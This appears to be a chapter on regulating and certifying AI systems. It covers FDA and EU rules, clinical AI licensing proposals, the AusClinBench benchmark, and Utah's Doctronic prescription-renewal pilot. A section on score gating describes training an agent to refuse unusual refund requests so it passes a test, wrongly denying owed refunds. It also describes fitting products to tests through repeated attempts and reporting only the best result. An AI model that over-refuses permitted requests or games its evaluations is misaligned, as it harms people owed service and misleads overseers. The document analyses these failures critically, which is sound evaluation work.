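Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as records and guidelines, and it must make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for those recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its guidance slightly in January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software for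 offering a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

An American version of AI Consult, the tool that Penda Health tested in Kenya, might meet these conditions because clinicians read its advice. The triage assistant can't meet them because it advises the public. The FDA also regulates devices according to their intended use, so much depends on what the maker claims. The maker of a general chatbot may avoid device rules by stating that the chatbot isn't meant for diagnosis, even though people ask it about the same symptoms.

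The maker of a device usually has to show the FDA that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. New types of low- or moderate-risk device have a separate route. In both cases the evidence has to concern the device and its stated use. The triage assistant's claimed limits on under-triage and over-triage could serve as acceptance criteria in an FDA submission, but a high MedQA score wouldn't show that the assistant met either limit.

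FDA authorization has no expiry date. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, but the maker can have certain changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass and their risks. For example, it might let the triage assistant's maker reword the assistant's questions if the reworded version under-triages at most 12 of 1,000 new emergency cases. Replacing the underlying language model would be harder to cover, because nobody can list in advance everything that will change.

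### The EU AI Act and NIST's guidance

The EU AI Act classifies systems by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, and AI in medical devices also counts as high-risk if the device needs a third-party assessment. The triage assistant could qualify on either ground. The refund agent meets neither condition, so the airline's main duty under the Act is to tell passengers they are dealing with an AI system.

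*Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the list, the maker does this internally. For medical devices, it is part of the existing device procedure, in which an approved organization called a notified body examines the evidence. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a maker could declare that the assistant under-triages 5% of emergencies but would have to justify that rate as appropriate.

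Certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the maker described the change in the original one. This gives makers an incentive to plan updates in advance, as the American plans do.

The 2024 text applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Makers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either pair of dates.

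NIST issues guidance on benchmark evaluation but doesn't certify systems. Its January 2026 draft covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the objective, run it, and analyze and report the results. The guidance is voluntary, but an insurer or regulator could make parts of it compulsory by refusing scores reported without the test settings and a measure of uncertainty.

### Licensing clinical AI by exam and supervised practice

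*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026, proposes licensing AI systems in much the same way as doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman explained the plan using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians.

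1. The system scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams.
2. It works under supervision in the clinic, where clinicians review its cases, until it has treated a set number of patients with adequate results.
3. It receives a license for a defined role in that setting. It might take medical histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician.
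4. It renews the license every one or two years and remains under monitoring.

Bergman mainly argues that tools that help existing doctors work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that having doctors see more patients may worsen burnout. Bergman says systems that handle some care with little or no supervision could add capacity, so patients who now wait weeks might get help sooner.

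The exams are the weakest part of the plan, because nearly all leading models would now pass them. Examiners have also reported only "pass" or "fail" for the first exam since 2022, so they would have to supply the median. But Bergman and colleagues use the exams only as a first screen. Most of the useful evidence would come from the supervised period, and its value depends on the number of patients. If clinicians reviewed 2,000 of the triage assistant's conversations, only about 100 would involve an emergency. Even if the assistant made no serious errors in those 100, they would be too few to rule out a serious error rate of 3% in emergencies.

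Bressman, who argued for licensing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, emphasizes evidence that exam scores don't provide. In the same interview, Bressman calls for studies of patients' outcomes, costs and access to care, and of harder-to-measure harms such as clinicians losing skills or trusting a system too readily. Bressman also wants states that experiment with licensing to set clear standards themselves rather than leave the terms to developers.

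Penn LDI and Bergman both want a national framework. Penn LDI reports that states are considering more than 250 bills on AI and have already passed others, including a Utah law that allows AI to prescribe some drugs and a California ban on using AI to deny insurance coverage. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. States would still decide what a certified system may do and who supervises it. Bergman would also require hospitals to test each system on their own patients, even if it has a federal license, and cites the Epic sepsis model in support.

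### A provisional license based on results

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) is a model bill for states. The institute argues that patients already suffer from shortages and delays, and that people will use AI for health care whether or not the law provides for it, so supervised use is safer than use outside the system.

Under the bill, which includes no exam, a company would receive a provisional license, normally for at least two years, during which the state could cap the number of patients or require physicians to review cases. The company would then get a full license if the state's licensing director found that its performance "meets or exceeds human benchmarks" and that it had met any other agreed safety benchmarks.

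Results with real patients are better evidence than exam answers, but the bill doesn't define "human benchmarks". The triage assistant in the earlier example would fail a comparison with typical nurses but pass one with people who decide alone. The director would have to choose the comparison, and the company would argue for the easier one.

The director can set a new benchmark that materially restricts what licensed AI services may do only with written evidence of a risk to patients and the votes of six of the nine advisory board members. The Cicero Institute intends this rule to stop doctors from using regulation to protect themselves from competition. It would also make it hard to raise a standard that turned out to be too low.

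Other provisions would let companies offer services to patients on less evidence. If the director misses the decision deadline, usually 90 days after the application is complete, the company could get a provisional license by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. That license would last up to 90 days or until the director decides. Limits on location and patient numbers also wouldn't apply to consenting patients with severe or multiple chronic conditions, among others, if a physician refers them or confirms their need. These patients may gain the most from faster care, but mistakes are also most dangerous for them.

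The triage assistant might not need a license. The bill exempts AI that merely advises users about non-critical conditions, but it requires a license for AI that independently triages patients. The maker could describe the same product either way. Since the assistant's job is to determine whether a condition is critical, nobody can separate users with critical conditions from the rest beforehand.

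### A minimum standard for the underlying model

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026), a general practitioner, proposes a standard for the AI models inside clinical products. Australian software makers rarely tell doctors which model they use, according to Epstein. Australia's medicines regulator already restricts certain medicines to ingredients from a permitted list. Epstein would similarly let a clinical product use any model that met a set standard on local rules, though the product would still need its own evaluation.

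The benchmark has 142 questions about Australian rules on subsidized drugs, billing, vaccination, doctors' legal duties and urgent warning signs. A program, rather than a judge model, compares each answer with a key. Epstein asked 28 models every question twice, first without the text of the relevant rule and then with it. Without the rule, the models scored from 51.5% to 92.7%. In 791 cases, a model failed at least one version of a question. In 684 of those, it failed without the rule but answered correctly with it.

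Epstein also reports *confident errors*, which are wrong answers given when the model could have declined to answer. Mistral Large got 59.6% of the questions right and made confident errors on the other 40.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 54.7% right, but it declined to answer about a fifth of the questions and made confident errors on 24.8%. The two models ran through different services, so the comparison is rough. If a product sends unanswered questions to a clinician, the less accurate model could be the safer component. A standard needs both a minimum accuracy and a maximum rate of confident errors, because a model could meet the error limit alone by never answering.

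A single test of a model could cover many products, and it would give regulators information that vendors often withhold. But Bergman and AIUC both argue that risk depends on how a company deploys a model. Epstein's results support them, since supplying the rule changed a model's score by up to 36 points. In a smaller experiment with ten models, web search raised scores to between 84% and 95%. A standard for models could therefore approve a model that a vendor then connects to outdated rules, or ban a model that would do well in a product with good sources.

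Epstein first set the pass mark at 90%, then raised it to 95% after seeing results, judging an error rate of one in ten too high for these rules. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 scored questions right. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, so its true accuracy could be above or below either mark. For a model's whole interval to lie above 95%, it would need at least 136 correct answers, so two mistakes in the answer key would be enough to fail a model that knew every rule.

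One answer key, on how long to treat a teenager after acute rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had replaced, so 19 of the 28 models lost the mark for giving the current answer. Epstein, who wrote all the keys alone, has since corrected this one and acknowledges that a real standard would need independent clinicians to review the keys, a body to keep the questions secret and a threshold fixed before anyone sees the results.

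### What happens when a score becomes a gate

If a company can't sell its product without a passing score, it has a strong reason to raise the score by any means the rules allow. Some of those means also improve the product, but others don't affect it or make it worse.

Training to the test is one of these. The refund agent's vendor knows that AIUC-1's testers look for forbidden payments, so it could train the agent to refuse any unusual request. In an invented example, this cuts wrongful payments from 2% of conversations to 0.5% but raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 6%. The agent does better on the test, even though its total error rate rises from 3% to 6.5%. That might suit an insurer that covers only wrongful payments, but it would hurt passengers who are owed refunds. The certifier can prevent this by also testing for wrongful refusals.

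A developer can also fit its product to a test's questions without seeing them, by submitting many versions and keeping each change that raises the score. The certifier should therefore limit the number of attempts and use new cases for the final decision.

Allowing several attempts also makes it easier to pass by luck. If the pass mark is 90% on a test of 200 cases, an agent with a true success rate of 87% has about a 12% chance of passing. If the vendor can take five tests with different cases and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 47%. Certifiers can stop this by registering each attempt before it starts and publishing every result.

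Test makers can report selectively too. Epstein discloses that the AusClinBench project would continue if it found that models fail, and that raising the threshold made that finding easier to reach. The change didn't affect the outcome, but a certifier in a similar position could decide who passes by changing the threshold after seeing the scores.

Buyers may also think a certificate covers more than it does. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* points out that AIUC-1 certificates usually apply to specific products, not a whole company. Yet vendors can put the badge in a website footer or sales material, and companies listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listing. If a vendor certifies an agent that answers an airline's baggage questions and later gives it a refund tool, the badge looks the same. For customer service agents, Fin advises buyers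 to ask for the full report. The airline should check that the report names the refund agent's model version, tools and data.

### Retesting after a change

AIUC lists changes that should lead an institution to reassess an agent, including a new model, prompt, tool, spending limit or group of customers. It generally prefers to retest only the affected parts if the institution can show that the rest is unaffected. This is reasonable for a change to software that blocks refunds above a fixed amount. It is riskier when the prompt or model changes, since one line of advice more than doubled a telecom agent's score in the experiment described earlier. After such a change, the certifier should repeat at least all the tests for serious errors.

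Comparing the old and new versions case by case shows changes that their totals can hide. Suppose versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the triage assistant each under-triage 10 of the same 1,000 emergencies. The new version may have corrected eight of the old errors and made eight new ones. If most of the new errors are missed strokes, the regulator should investigate, even though the total is unchanged. The regulator also needs new cases before renewing approval, because the maker has now seen these.

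A system's answers can also become wrong without the system changing. AusClinBench includes a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models answered incorrectly when they didn't have the new recommendation, and 25 gave the earlier Australian recommendation. A model that answered correctly before the change would have failed afterwards.

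The test needs upkeep for the same reason. Epstein used a program to check that each source still contained the sentence behind the answer, but this check didn't catch the outdated answer key for rheumatic fever. An old article usually keeps its wording after a new guideline replaces it, so someone also has to search for newer guidance.

### Monitoring, retiring tests and withdrawing approval

AIUC-1's quarterly tests could leave a new fault undetected for up to three months. The airline could find it sooner by having auditors check 100 random refund conversations a week. Suppose the normal error rate is 2%, and six or more errors in a week trigger an investigation. The airline would then have slightly less than one false alarm a year on average. If an update raised the error rate to 6%, the auditors would have about a 56% chance of noticing in the first week and about a 91% chance within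 three weeks.

The triage assistant is harder to monitor because its maker would need to follow up with users or, with their permission, check later hospital records. Complaints alone would miss people who died or never learned that the advice was wrong.

After a serious error, investigators need to reconstruct what the system did. The Cicero Institute's model act requires companies to keep a record of each version's logic for two years so that the state can replay a patient's case. But it exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another company's language model. If the triage assistant ran on such a model, the state might have the assistant's prompts and settings but not the model that generated its advice.

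A certifier should stop using a test to grant or renew approval once almost every system passes it, because the remaining differences between scores may then come mainly from mistakes in the answer key. The old test can still serve as a quick check after updates, since a sudden failure on easy questions indicates a problem. The certifier should introduce the replacement test before retiring the old one, so that it can run the same systems on both.

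Whether approval expires also determines who has to act when the evidence gets old. If approval lapses after a year, the maker has to show that the system still deserves it, whereas if it has no end date, as with FDA authorization, the regulator has to find a reason to intervene. Short approvals cost more, and they can deprive patients of a useful system if renewal is slow.

A system can lose its approval without being switched off. AIUC suggests that institutions record whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended or retired. The airline could restrict the refund agent by requiring an employee to approve each payment, and the triage assistant could send its users to a nurse line while investigators look into an error. Going back to the last approved version is often quickest, but it's possible only if the supplier still offers the old model. The certifier and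 the maker should agree before launch on these steps and on how many errors would trigger each one. The insurance policy should state whether the airline stays covered while the certificate is suspended, since the agent may already have made costly mistakes that nobody has found.

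## A worked case: Utah's permission for an AI system to renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the country's first state-approved program in which AI takes part in such decisions. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. State and federal law don't technically allow software to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its rules and the FDA signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

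The company's study, the agreement, the objections and some of the results are public, so outsiders can check each step from the evidence to the permission.

### The study in urgent care

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. In each visit, the system interviewed the patient by text, then wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received this note and saw the same patient by video. GPT-4 then compared the system's note with the clinician's, and classified the top diagnoses as matching in 405 visits (81%) and the treatment plans as compatible in 496 (99.2%).

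Some features of the study made agreement more likely. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that reading the AI's note first could have influenced the clinicians. In one of their published examples, the AI's leading diagnosis for a woman with a sore throat was a viral infection, and its plan was to give an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had strep, diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. But under "Plan" the clinician wrote only that they had reviewed the plan "from intake", which apparently means the AI's plan. GPT-4 counted the two plans as compatible, although it was partly comparing the AI's plan with itself.

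The standard for judging plans compatible was also generous. The system's notes often list treatments for several possible diagnoses, so some part is likely to fit whatever the clinician decided. When GPT-4 rated how similarly a clinician would interpret each case from the two notes, the average rating was only 6.1 out of 10.

A physician then reviewed 97 visits where GPT-4 had judged that the AI's and the clinician's top diagnoses differed. (Subtracting 405 from 500 gives 95, and the study doesn't explain the difference.) The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 visits and the clinician's in 9, judged the diagnoses to be the same in 36, and couldn't decide in 17. The physician could tell which notes came from the AI. Every author owns shares in Doctronic. The researchers didn't follow up with the patients, and they state that their findings show agreement, not accuracy.

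### From urgent care to long-term prescriptions

Doctronic cited this study in its proposal to the state, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025. The proposal mentions that the reviewer preferred the AI's note in 36.1% of the disputed cases, but not that the reviewer preferred the clinician's in 9.3% or couldn't choose between them in the rest. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results convinced Doctronic's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

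In Kane's terms this is an extrapolation, and it is the weakest step in the case, because the two tasks need different information.

| | Urgent-care visit | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is wrong, and what should happen now? | Is this drug still right for this patient? |
| Most useful facts | Today's symptoms | Changes since the last visit, test results, other drugs |
| Typical serious error | Missing a dangerous illness | Continuing a drug that has become dangerous |

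A patient taking lisinopril for high blood pressure could feel well while their kidneys are failing and their potassium is rising. A blood test would show this, but an interview about symptoms might not. A system that agreed with clinicians about every sore throat in the study could still renew this patient's prescription.

The state has conceded much of this point. In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy warned against treating emergency prescribing and long-term renewals as interchangeable, because a patient's history matters most in long-term care. The system checks each request against Surescripts, a network that records dispensed prescriptions but doesn't reliably include laboratory results or doctors' notes.

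The study provides some relevant evidence, because a renewal also begins with an interview, and the system produced a usable note in all but one of the 500 visits. This supports the claim that the system can take a history, which is only part of deciding whether to renew a drug.

### What the agreement requires

Besides the study, Utah relied on a review of the plan by several medical professionals before launch. The agreement also divides the pilot into phases in which physicians check less and less of the system's work. The last column below uses the 3/*n* rule to give the upper 95% bound on the error rate.

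| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Bound if reviewers find no serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

These bounds assume that reviewers catch every serious error, and they apply only to the overall mix of drugs. The original list had about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would provide fewer than two cases per drug on average. If 5% of the patients took blood thinners, phase one would include about 12 such patients. Even with no errors in those 12 cases, the true error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 22%.

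The state has since fixed part of this problem. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If a group had no serious errors, the upper bound on its serious error rate would then be 1.2%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already described the rule this way in January 2026, but the signed agreement counted 250 patients in total.

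Physicians could miss rare errors for a long time in phase three. Suppose the system makes 5,000 renewals a month and 0.2% of them are serious errors (both figures are invented). Patients would receive ten dangerous renewals a month, and physicians who reviewed 5% of cases would see about one every two months.

The agreement lists "benchmarks" for each phase, such as the share of requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often pharmacists ask for a physician. It gives no number for any of them, so it is unclear whether 80% agreement would be enough to let the system work without prior review, or whether even 98% would be too low. For some benchmarks, it is also unclear whether a higher or lower value is better. A higher approval rate could mean that the system correctly handles more requests or that it approves more requests it shouldn't.

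Utah has set a numerical threshold for newer pilots in which AI systems diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. Before physicians can switch to reviewing prescriptions after they are issued, they must agree with the system at least 95% of the time, and the system must stop every time a rule requires it to.

### Does phase two still review every case?

Phase two most likely still requires review of every case, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients in that phase. In April 2026 the state also said that phase two requires clinician review soon after each prescription and that random sampling is reserved for phase three, so the 10% figure probably belongs to phase three. The state's later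 list of contract changes mentions the new rule for entering phase two and the deletion of two drugs, but no reduction in review.

The difference matters for the evidence, because reviewing only a tenth of the 1,000 patients' cases would raise the bound from 0.3% to 3%.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all from phase one. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and considered the other 31% overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

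Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither outlet gives the number of cases, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 95%, compared with about 89% to 93% for 1,000 renewals.

The percentages can at least show what would happen in 1,000 typical requests.

| System's decision | Requests | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
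|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **848** | **152** |

Overall, the first physician agreed with the system in about 85% of requests. A system that approved everything would have agreed with the physicians in about 74% (the 655 good renewals plus the 87 unnecessary referrals). Doctronic's system does better, so it can distinguish some of the requests that need a physician from those that don't.

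The 65 disputed renewals matter most for safety. In phase one a physician can stop them, but in phase two they would go to the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them. They aren't all errors, since a physician may ask for a laboratory result that turns out to be normal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and reports that Doctronic's analyses put the risk in disputed cases at minor to moderate at most. These results are reassuring about the pilot, but they are little evidence of how the system would perform alone, because physicians had checked every renewal.

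One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs, which could cut the 87 unnecessary referrals. The state, however, welcomed overcaution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. If the company does tune the system, the 91% figure will apply only to the old version, and the new version may approve some requests that the old one was right to refer.

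### How 91% became 97%

When the first physician wanted more information about a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. That figure is accurate, but it can't be read as a better estimate of how often the system was right.

Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician can turn an objection into an approval, but nobody rechecks the renewals that the first physician wrongly approved.

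Suppose the system recommends 1,000 renewals, and a second physician who is exactly as strict as the first reviews all of them.

| | Second physician approves | Second physician objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First physician approves** | 850 | 60 | 910 |
| **First physician objects** | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| **Total** | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The bottom row, where the first physician objected, matches the published results. The second physician overruled 60 of those 90 objections, which brings the number of renewals approved by at least one physician to 970. The split of the other 910 is invented, because the second physician never saw those cases. In this example, each physician approves 91% of the renewals, at least one approves in 97% of cases, and both approve in 85%. These three figures measure different things, and the state could have reported any of them if it had collected the missing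 data.

The 97% is weak evidence. If two physicians each approved a random 91% of renewals without reading them, about 99% of the renewals would have at least one approval.

Which agreement rate is used could decide whether a system advances. Under the 95% requirement for Utah's newer pilots, 91% would fail and 97% would pass. That requirement doesn't apply to Doctronic, but a regulator that adopts such a threshold needs to specify in advance which rate it means.

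The urgent-care study had the same asymmetry. Its reviewer found that 36 apparent disagreements about the diagnosis were really matches, but didn't check the apparent matches for hidden disagreements.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a more useful comparison. It says that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. If so, the system's disagreements with physicians may be mostly ordinary differences of opinion. But second opinions on disputed cases alone can't show how often physicians agree, because those are the cases where they are most likely to differ. To measure how often they agree, the second physician would also have to review a random sample of the renewals that the first one approved.

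Even perfect agreement between the physicians and the system would not show that the system had gathered all the relevant information, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information it had gathered. If that information omitted a patient's hospital stay the month before, the reviewer may not have known about it either.

### The objections and the state's reply

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter of 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They mainly argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether side effects or interactions have appeared. Without that review, they warned, patients could stay on a poor treatment for months or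 years. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar argument in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), adding that laboratory tests may be overdue.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the agreement temporarily suspends specific rules so the state can gather evidence, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. The agreement says it is not an endorsement. The state also argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal in phase one.

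This is a good answer to the request for an immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when a physician checks the prescription only after it is issued or, for most patients, not at all. The safety of phase one with a physician present can't show that the physician is unnecessary.

The state's stronger argument is about the care patients get now. Its May memo cites estimates that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medication and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Many doctors' offices approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. A system that asks every patient about side effects could improve on that. But the state admits in the memo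 that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know their history.

The office decided against requiring access to each patient's health record. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and record the reasons when they decline. One reason for not requiring access was that the list of drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo, the office proposed requiring current laboratory values before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. The memo's reasoning therefore supports mandatory access to laboratory results for at least some drugs.

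Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, and the office responded by proposing stricter rules for several of them. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the pilot. The office might have caught these problems before launch if it had consulted board members earlier.

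### The independent review and the pilot's status

By the summer of 2026 the state had started an independent review of Doctronic's data. The state's status page, slides and published answers to questions don't give an outcome. An earlier test by outside specialists found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, though the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

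Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026. The state says in its published answers that the office must decide on any extension, and the answers don't record a decision.

Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that Utah approved three more pilots in October, which could eventually lead to AI providing care plans and drugs without human review. New proposals will have to pass a review by outside evaluators before approval, a safeguard that didn't apply to Doctronic's proposal.

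In its May memo, the office wrote that nobody could yet describe the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals with confidence, partly because people who choose such a service may differ from other patients. The office also reported on its status page that there was no robust evidence of benefit. These positions are reasonable for a state running an experiment, and they mean the permission shouldn't be cited elsewhere as proof that the system is safe.

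### Evidence that would have supported the permission directly

A direct test would start from a claim about renewals. For example, in each group of drugs, the system might be allowed to approve at most 1 in 100 of the requests that a physician with the full health record would refuse as unsafe. (This limit and the other figures below are invented.)

The best way to test such a claim before letting the system act alone is to run it silently in ordinary clinics, where its decisions would be recorded but not acted on. Patients who ask their own clinic for a renewal would also answer the system's questions, and physicians who don't work for the company would decide each case from the full record. This would reveal the dangerous requests that the system misses because it had no record of a test result or a hospital stay.

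Unsafe requests are probably rare, so the test would need many requests to include enough unsafe ones. If 2% of requests are unsafe, 15,000 would include about 300 unsafe ones. If the system approved none of those 300, the upper bound on the share of unsafe requests it approves would be 1%. To show that the system meets the limit in every group of drugs, the tester would need about 300 unsafe requests in each. The tester could create more of them from past records, by having actors play patients whose records show that a renewal would have been harmful. The actors would answer only what the system asks.

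The claim that the system helps people take their medication needs a separate trial. The state could offer the service to a randomly chosen half of eligible patients and use pharmacy records to compare how many days each group went without their drugs. It could also compare overdue laboratory tests, hospital visits and how often another clinician soon stopped or changed a renewed drug. Serious harm would probably be too rare to measure in a modest trial, but gaps in treatment are common enough to count.

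All of this should come before phase two, though none of it was needed before phase one, in which a physician approved every renewal. Phase one could have supplied some of it with little extra work, because physicians were already reading every case. They could have recorded their own decision before seeing the system's recommendation, and a second physician could have reviewed a random sample of the approvals as well as the objections.
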